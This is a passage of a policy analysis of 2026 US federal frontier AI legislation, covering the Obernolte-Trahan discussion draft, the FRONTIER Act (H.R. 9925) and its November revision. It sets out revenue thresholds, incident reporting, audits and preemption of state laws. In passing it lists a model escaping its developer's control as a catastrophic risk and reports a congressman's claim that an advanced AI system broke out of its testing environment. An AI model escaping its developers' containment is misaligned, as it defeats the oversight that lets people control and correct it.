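The federal duties depend on computing power and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. A company that has trained one, or started to, is a "frontier developer" if it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million the year before. Above $500 million it is a "large frontier developer". Three companies that had each trained a frontier model would have these duties:

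| Duty | $40 million revenue | $200 million revenue | $600 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | No | No | Yes |
| Hire a licensed independent auditor | No | No | Yes |
| Not retaliate against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

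The $40 million company could be a laboratory funded by investors that trains a very powerful model before it has much to sell. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws set no minimum revenue for an ordinary frontier developer, so this company has some duties under them. Under the draft, it would lose those duties and gain no federal safety duties.

The $200 million company would have to publish each model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment made under the company's framework. It would not be required to have a framework, though, so it might have no results to publish. It would have 15 days to tell CAISI about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company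 would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

The $600 million company would also have to publish a framework explaining how it judges whether a model poses a catastrophic risk and how it addresses that risk. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about in certain ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The framework would have to cover models the company uses only internally.

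Every six months, a private auditor licensed by CAISI, called an independent verification organization, would check whether the company followed the law and its own framework. The auditor would also judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, which the draft takes to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That would be very hard for an auditor to judge. Auditors would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

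A developer that broke the transparency rules, or a large developer that refused to hire an auditor or give one access, could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. The U.S. attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who opted in. States could therefore act if the Justice Department did nothing, which Trahan's office says keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". If the department filed its own case over the same violations, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended.

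The draft would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for it, compared with $15 million now. CAISI would test models, write voluntary standards and license the auditors, but it could not block a release. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the draft provides for neither pre-market review nor licensing of models.

The whistleblower section would give workers who suffered retaliation their jobs back and double back pay, but only if they had reported a violation of federal law or what they reasonably believed was one. Bullock considers this limit a serious defect because developing a dangerous model may be legal.

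The other titles are less contentious. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, they would make employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, extend a cyber threat information-sharing law to 2035, and give researchers data and computing power through a national AI research resource.

### The sponsors' case for one national rule

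Obernolte and Trahan explained their reasons in a joint Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the day the draft was released. They credited California, New York and Illinois with "serious work" but wrote that AI's risks cross state lines. Companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty, so "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". A single standard, they said, would cover every American and spare developers from having to "navigate dozens of different legal regimes". They also argued that only a law written by both parties would survive changes of Congress and president.

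The zip code argument is a good one for a federal law, but it supports a floor just as well as a ceiling. People in Ohio would get the same new protection if New York kept its 72-hour deadline. The case for a ceiling rests on the burden of many different rules, and in June 2026 that burden was small for frontier developers. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the three state laws as substantially identical. The sponsors' case was stronger for laws that states might pass next. Houchin argued from competition, warning in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that fifty sets of rules would leave the country "falling behind China".

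### Objections from both directions

Lieu, Obernolte's partner on the task force, rejected the draft within hours. He and the other two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission wrote in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. They did not name any provision they would change.

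More than 200 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress on 16 June to drop the preemption. The signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026), so Trahan could not attribute the letter to her own party's left. They wrote that the draft would override laws on developing any AI model "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). That is true of nearly all developers except the largest, who would get a fairly demanding federal framework. For example, a state could not require the developer of a small hiring model to test it for bias before release, and the draft would not require it either.

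Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) criticized the draft's distinction between development and deployment. The advocacy group, which favors AI safety rules, conceded that the split had "some intuitive appeal" but argued that all the core safety work happens during development. Under the draft, a state could still punish a landlord for using a discriminatory screening tool but would have trouble requiring the tool's developer to train it differently.

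Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* claimed more than the draft's text supports. The consumer group said states would lose the tools to address harms including housing discrimination, consumer fraud and deepfakes. Most state laws on those subjects govern what people do with AI, and the draft preserves them. The group correctly noted that the draft contained no federal protection against discrimination. The draft also contained no federal protections for children. Obernolte's spokesperson told The Daily Signal that he intended to put those in separate legislation (*Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

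Some opponents of the draft liked much of it apart from preemption. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) called the transparency rules and workforce training worth doing, and said Congress could pass them without "a federal ban on state regulation of AI". Congress could do so, but Obernolte had spent months seeking a Democratic partner's agreement to preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call.

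Critics on the right had conflicting objections. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. NetChoice supported the effort in general but objected to the "aggressive auditing regime", which it thought could expose trade secrets. Two other industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, backed the draft.

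The June draft would have given very little to Republicans and companies that wanted relief from state laws on AI use. The 2025 moratorium and the White House framework both covered more than laws on development. Under the June draft, an employer that screened applicants with AI in twenty states would still face each state's rules on the practice. The patchwork of state laws Houchin described would remain for businesses that use AI, which far outnumber developers.

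### Whether the preemption outweighed the rest

Bullock, who works on AI law and cares mainly about catastrophic risk, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI. He still concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good.

Bullock values the federal rules because of what agencies could do with them. California's law lets a company comply with a vague safety document, and he cites xAI's as an example. Under the federal rules, the Commerce Department could set minimum standards for such documents. Illinois requires audits but lets developers pick and pay their auditors with little state supervision, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. Under the federal rules, CAISI could revoke a lax auditor's license. Bullock admits that these advantages depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little interest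 in AI safety. He also found a gap in enforcement, since a developer might hire an auditor, open its files and then ignore the auditor's recommendations.

He first objects to the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", which appears in no existing preemption law. He expects judges to consider what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By analogy, a chatbot law that companies could obey only by retraining their models would be preempted, even if it never mentioned training.

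The analogy is weaker than Bullock suggests. As he notes, the meat law's preemption language was broader. The June draft also expressly protects state laws on the "distribution" and "offering" of AI products and, according to its findings, is aimed at state regulation "specifically targeting" development. A judge could reasonably conclude that a child safety law targets chatbots and affects training only incidentally. But the judge would also see that Section 121 would preempt almost nothing if states could attach any condition to a model's release. No one can predict with much confidence which state laws courts would find preempted.

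Bullock gives more weight to the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models grow more capable and their risks become harder to deny. He fears that the 2026 rules might stay in place indefinitely. The sunset partly addresses this fear, since Congress would have to vote to keep the preemption. But the audits would expire on the same day, and members who wanted to keep them might have to accept more preemption.

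Trahan gave the sponsors' reply in an interview, Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). She called the draft "an opening bid" and said that preemption without a meaningful federal standard "is a moratorium, and I won't sign onto that". She said states would keep full authority over deployment and use, where AI affects people's housing, jobs and health care. Drawing that line was difficult but possible, she said, and the European Union already has separate rules for general-purpose models. She said the sunset would allow mistakes to be corrected and force Congress to revisit the subject.

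By that test, Section 121 is a moratorium for every model below the frontier. Trahan would answer that she left small companies out deliberately, to place the burden where catastrophic risks arise. That is a reason to spare them federal duties, but it does not explain why states should be unable to impose any, particularly over harms such as bias that are unrelated to catastrophe. Bullock's conclusion on this point holds up without any prediction about the courts, because the clause covers "any" model and the safety duties cover very few.

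The sponsors could fix much of this by amendment. Bullock thought most safety advocates would support the bill, or at least stop opposing it, if it preempted only the state laws it replaced. Trahan told Hendrix that the draft already preserved state laws on the "design" of AI systems, but the list in Section 121 does not include that word. She said that if the text could override state consumer protection or civil rights law, "that's a problem I want to fix".

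## The FRONTIER Act and its revision, July to December 2026

Three weeks after releasing the June draft, Obernolte advanced two of its less contentious parts as separate bills without the preemption clause. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved his bill to write CAISI into law. It also voted 29 to 0 for his bill to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a shared computing program that began as a pilot in 2024.

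CAISI's budget and staffing were unresolved. The bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, the figure in the June draft, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. Babin, the committee's chair, also wanted more money for CAISI but did not want the funding to endanger the bill, and he promised to settle the amount later.

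These were the "bite-sized pieces" that Obernolte had recommended in 2024, but passing them separately made the bargain over state law harder. A member who wanted a stronger CAISI could now vote for one without accepting any preemption, so supporters of preemption would have to win votes with the safety rules attached to it.

### What H.R. 9925 would require of developers

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced those safety rules, with a rewritten preemption clause, as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act). The four members who had joined them in June cosponsored the bill. Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

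The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. A company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer whatever its revenue. A laboratory with $40 million in revenue, which would have had almost no obligations under the June draft, would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. The deadline for reporting an incident would be 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois, instead of the June draft's 15 days. The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

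A large frontier developer is one that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would also have to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk that met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, register with the Commerce Department, and normally report every three months on the risks of models it used internally. An outside auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed its framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, who would not need a license. Bullock had criticized Illinois for a similar arrangement, although H.R. 9925 bars payments that depend on the audit's result and auditors with a financial interest in the developer.

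Only a very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed independent verification organization to judge its precautions. The June draft would have required this of every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The sponsors narrowed the reach of these most demanding audits while extending the basic duties to more companies.

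Developers enter the upper tiers only if they pass both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion but had almost no revenue would have only the basic duties. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods let a company build a dangerous model for $500 million, officials could not extend the framework requirement to that company without a new law.

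Bullock had also worried that a developer might hire an auditor and then ignore the advice. Under H.R. 9925, a very large developer would have 14 days to tell its auditor what it was doing about any recommended corrections. The auditor would then give an opinion on whether those steps were enough, and the developer would have to send the opinion to the Under Secretary. But the bill sets no specific penalty for failing to make the corrections. Officials could learn of a serious weakness and still have no clear power to order the company to fix it.

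Unlike the June draft, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model in an emergency. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding that the danger remained. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill would also prevent any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

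For ordinary violations, the bill keeps the June draft's penalties and the states' power to sue. The Under Secretary would write the rules and license the auditors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, which every other under secretary in the department needs.

### Which state laws the bill would preempt

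Section 9 would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas. These are disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and reports to government about AI incidents.

This is much narrower than the June clause, which covered the development of any model. California's law on training data summaries would probably survive, because its disclosures are not about catastrophic risk. A state could also require the developer of a hiring model to test it for bias before release, which the June draft would have prevented. The bill expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI systems, including rules on sexual content, self-harm and age verification. The child safety laws Bullock was worried about would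 therefore be much less likely to be preempted.

The bill does not define "new", so its effect on existing state laws is unclear. If a new obligation is one that a state imposes after the federal act takes effect, California, New York and Illinois could keep enforcing their current frontier safety laws but could not add to them, and other states could not copy those laws. If it is one that goes beyond what the federal act requires, the act would preempt the stricter parts of both existing and future state laws.

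The sponsors appear to have meant the second. A summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" the California, New York and Illinois laws, which would make little sense if all three survived. But Congress would vote only on the bill, and some judges give such summaries little or no weight. A state defending its law could make a serious argument that a duty already in force is not new. The sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a date or naming the laws.

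The clause on incident reports may also reach further than intended. The other two subjects are tied to catastrophic risk, but this one covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any kind. Suppose a state required the developer of a medical diagnosis model to report failures that endangered patients. To defend that law, the state could point to the subject's heading, which refers to "frontier AI", but the text beneath it is broader.

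Finally, the July clause has no sunset. The June draft would have displaced more state laws, but only for three years. Under H.R. 9925, states that wanted stricter audits in 2030 would need a majority in both chambers to change the ban, and probably a president willing to sign the change.

### Why some critics of the June draft changed their minds

Bullock, who had concluded that the June draft would do more harm than good, called H.R. 9925 "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". He still wanted some flaws fixed and thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI considered the bill "meaningfully better" than the June draft. Nat Purser of the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) had also had concerns about that draft, but said the new bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions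 had eased them.

These comments come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise that Rep. Lori Trahan's office compiled within a week of the bill's introduction. A sponsor's office naturally leaves out the bill's critics. Bullock's change of mind is still good evidence that the revision was substantial, because he had published detailed objections and the July text addresses several of them.

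Even in this friendly selection, AVERI asked the sponsors to make sure that state laws "are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready". Section 9 has no delayed start, so preemption would begin when the bill became law. Large developers would then have a year to publish frameworks and hire their first compliance auditors. Licensed auditors would take longer, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and would then have to find and license an auditor able to take on a client. Very large developers would have another year after that to hire one. If officials used all their time, it would be at least a year and a half before the requirement applied to anyone, and if no suitable auditor applied for a license, it would never take effect.

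Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made this gap one of its main objections. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the changes since June but warned that the audit market would take "years to set up" while states would lose their powers at once. The group also objected to the lack of a sunset clause and to letting developers make the initial decision on whether to release a dangerous model. Under the bill, an auditor could criticize a very large developer's judgment, and the Secretary could intervene in an emergency, but no company would need permission before a release.

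The sponsors had also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace* called them the best-thought-out part of that draft and found the omission odd, because H.R. 9925 would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially. An employee could use that channel, but the bill would not protect them if the company found out and fired them. State whistleblower laws would probably still apply, since retaliation is not one of the three preempted subjects.

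On 16 September, a coalition that included ARI, Encode AI, Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action wrote to Senate leaders, citing a summer of AI incidents and whistleblower accounts. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition asked for mandatory safety standards set by government and for federal minimum standards that states could exceed. The letter did not mention the FRONTIER Act, but Section 9 of the bill clearly does not meet the second request. Encode's signature is significant because the group had praised the bill in July, while saying that important issues remained.

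The bill nevertheless became a standard for judging other bills. In October, Politico published a leaked draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

### The bill in committee and the November elections

The House referred H.R. 9925 to Energy and Commerce on the day of its introduction, and to the Science Committee for the parts within its jurisdiction. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action as of early September. As chair of Energy and Commerce, Guthrie largely controls which bills it considers. Obernolte's seat on the committee and his new leadership post gave him access to Guthrie but no power to schedule a vote.

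Committee approval would not have been enough either. House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). With those bills still waiting, a contested one that would override state law had poor prospects before the elections.

In November Democrats won control of the next Congress, which meant Republican committee chairs would soon lose their power to block Trahan's bill. She had said in the spring that she did not want to wait until Democrats chaired the committees before acting on AI. On 19 November her office released a revised FRONTIER Act that made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

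For a state that wants tougher audits than the federal government requires, the three versions have very different results:

| Text | Stricter audit law already in force | Stricter audit law passed later | When the limit on states ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Falls where it regulates development | Falls where it regulates development | After three years, unless Congress renews it |
| July bill | Falls on the sponsors' reading, but "new" leaves room for doubt | Falls | No end date |
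| November revision | Stands | Stands | No such limit |

Under the revision, a developer would have to satisfy both the federal audit rules and any stricter state ones. Two sets of auditors could ask for the same files, or the same incident could have different reporting deadlines. A state could still set and enforce stricter rules if the federal rule was weak or the Under Secretary enforced it weakly.

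The revision would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, whose officials could order a developer to correct problems. This addresses the weakness in the July bill, which gave officials no clear power, except in an emergency, to act against a developer that didn't follow its auditor's recommendations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision still relies on independent verification organizations and would let the government block dangerous models. The revision meets the September coalition's request on state law, but not its request for government standards, because it has no binding federal safety standards.

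Trahan had praised the July bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard", but four months later she gave up the single standard. The elections are a likely reason, because she had accepted preemption to work with a Republican majority and from January would no longer need that majority to pass a bill in the House. Outside pressure probably contributed too. State legislators from both parties had opposed preemption since June, and safety groups that liked the rest of the bill kept asking for a federal floor that states could exceed. Trahan would still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump could veto the bill.

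### Obernolte and the revised bill

Hashim and colleagues reported that Obernolte was "not formally on the new bill" as of 4 December, though Trahan said she was still talking with him. His absence does not amount to opposition. He may want changes before he signs on, or he may be unwilling to sponsor a bill without preemption. The second explanation would fit his record better, because he has argued since 2024 that differing state rules for AI models hurt innovation, and his office presented the July bill as a way to "prevent a patchwork of state regulations". The November revision would allow state rules to diverge further.

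Franklin and Houchin, the other Republican sponsors of the July bill, do not appear to have joined the revision either. Hashim and colleagues describe a different proposal, the SAFE AI Act, as the only bipartisan one of the three main AI bills then before Congress. That discussion draft, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, also leaves stronger state laws in place, so at least one House Republican is willing to back federal AI rules without preemption.

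Obernolte is still the lead sponsor of H.R. 9925, and Trahan's revision does not change the bill's text. But the bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Obernolte would then have to reintroduce his version in a House run by Democrats, or negotiate with Trahan over hers.
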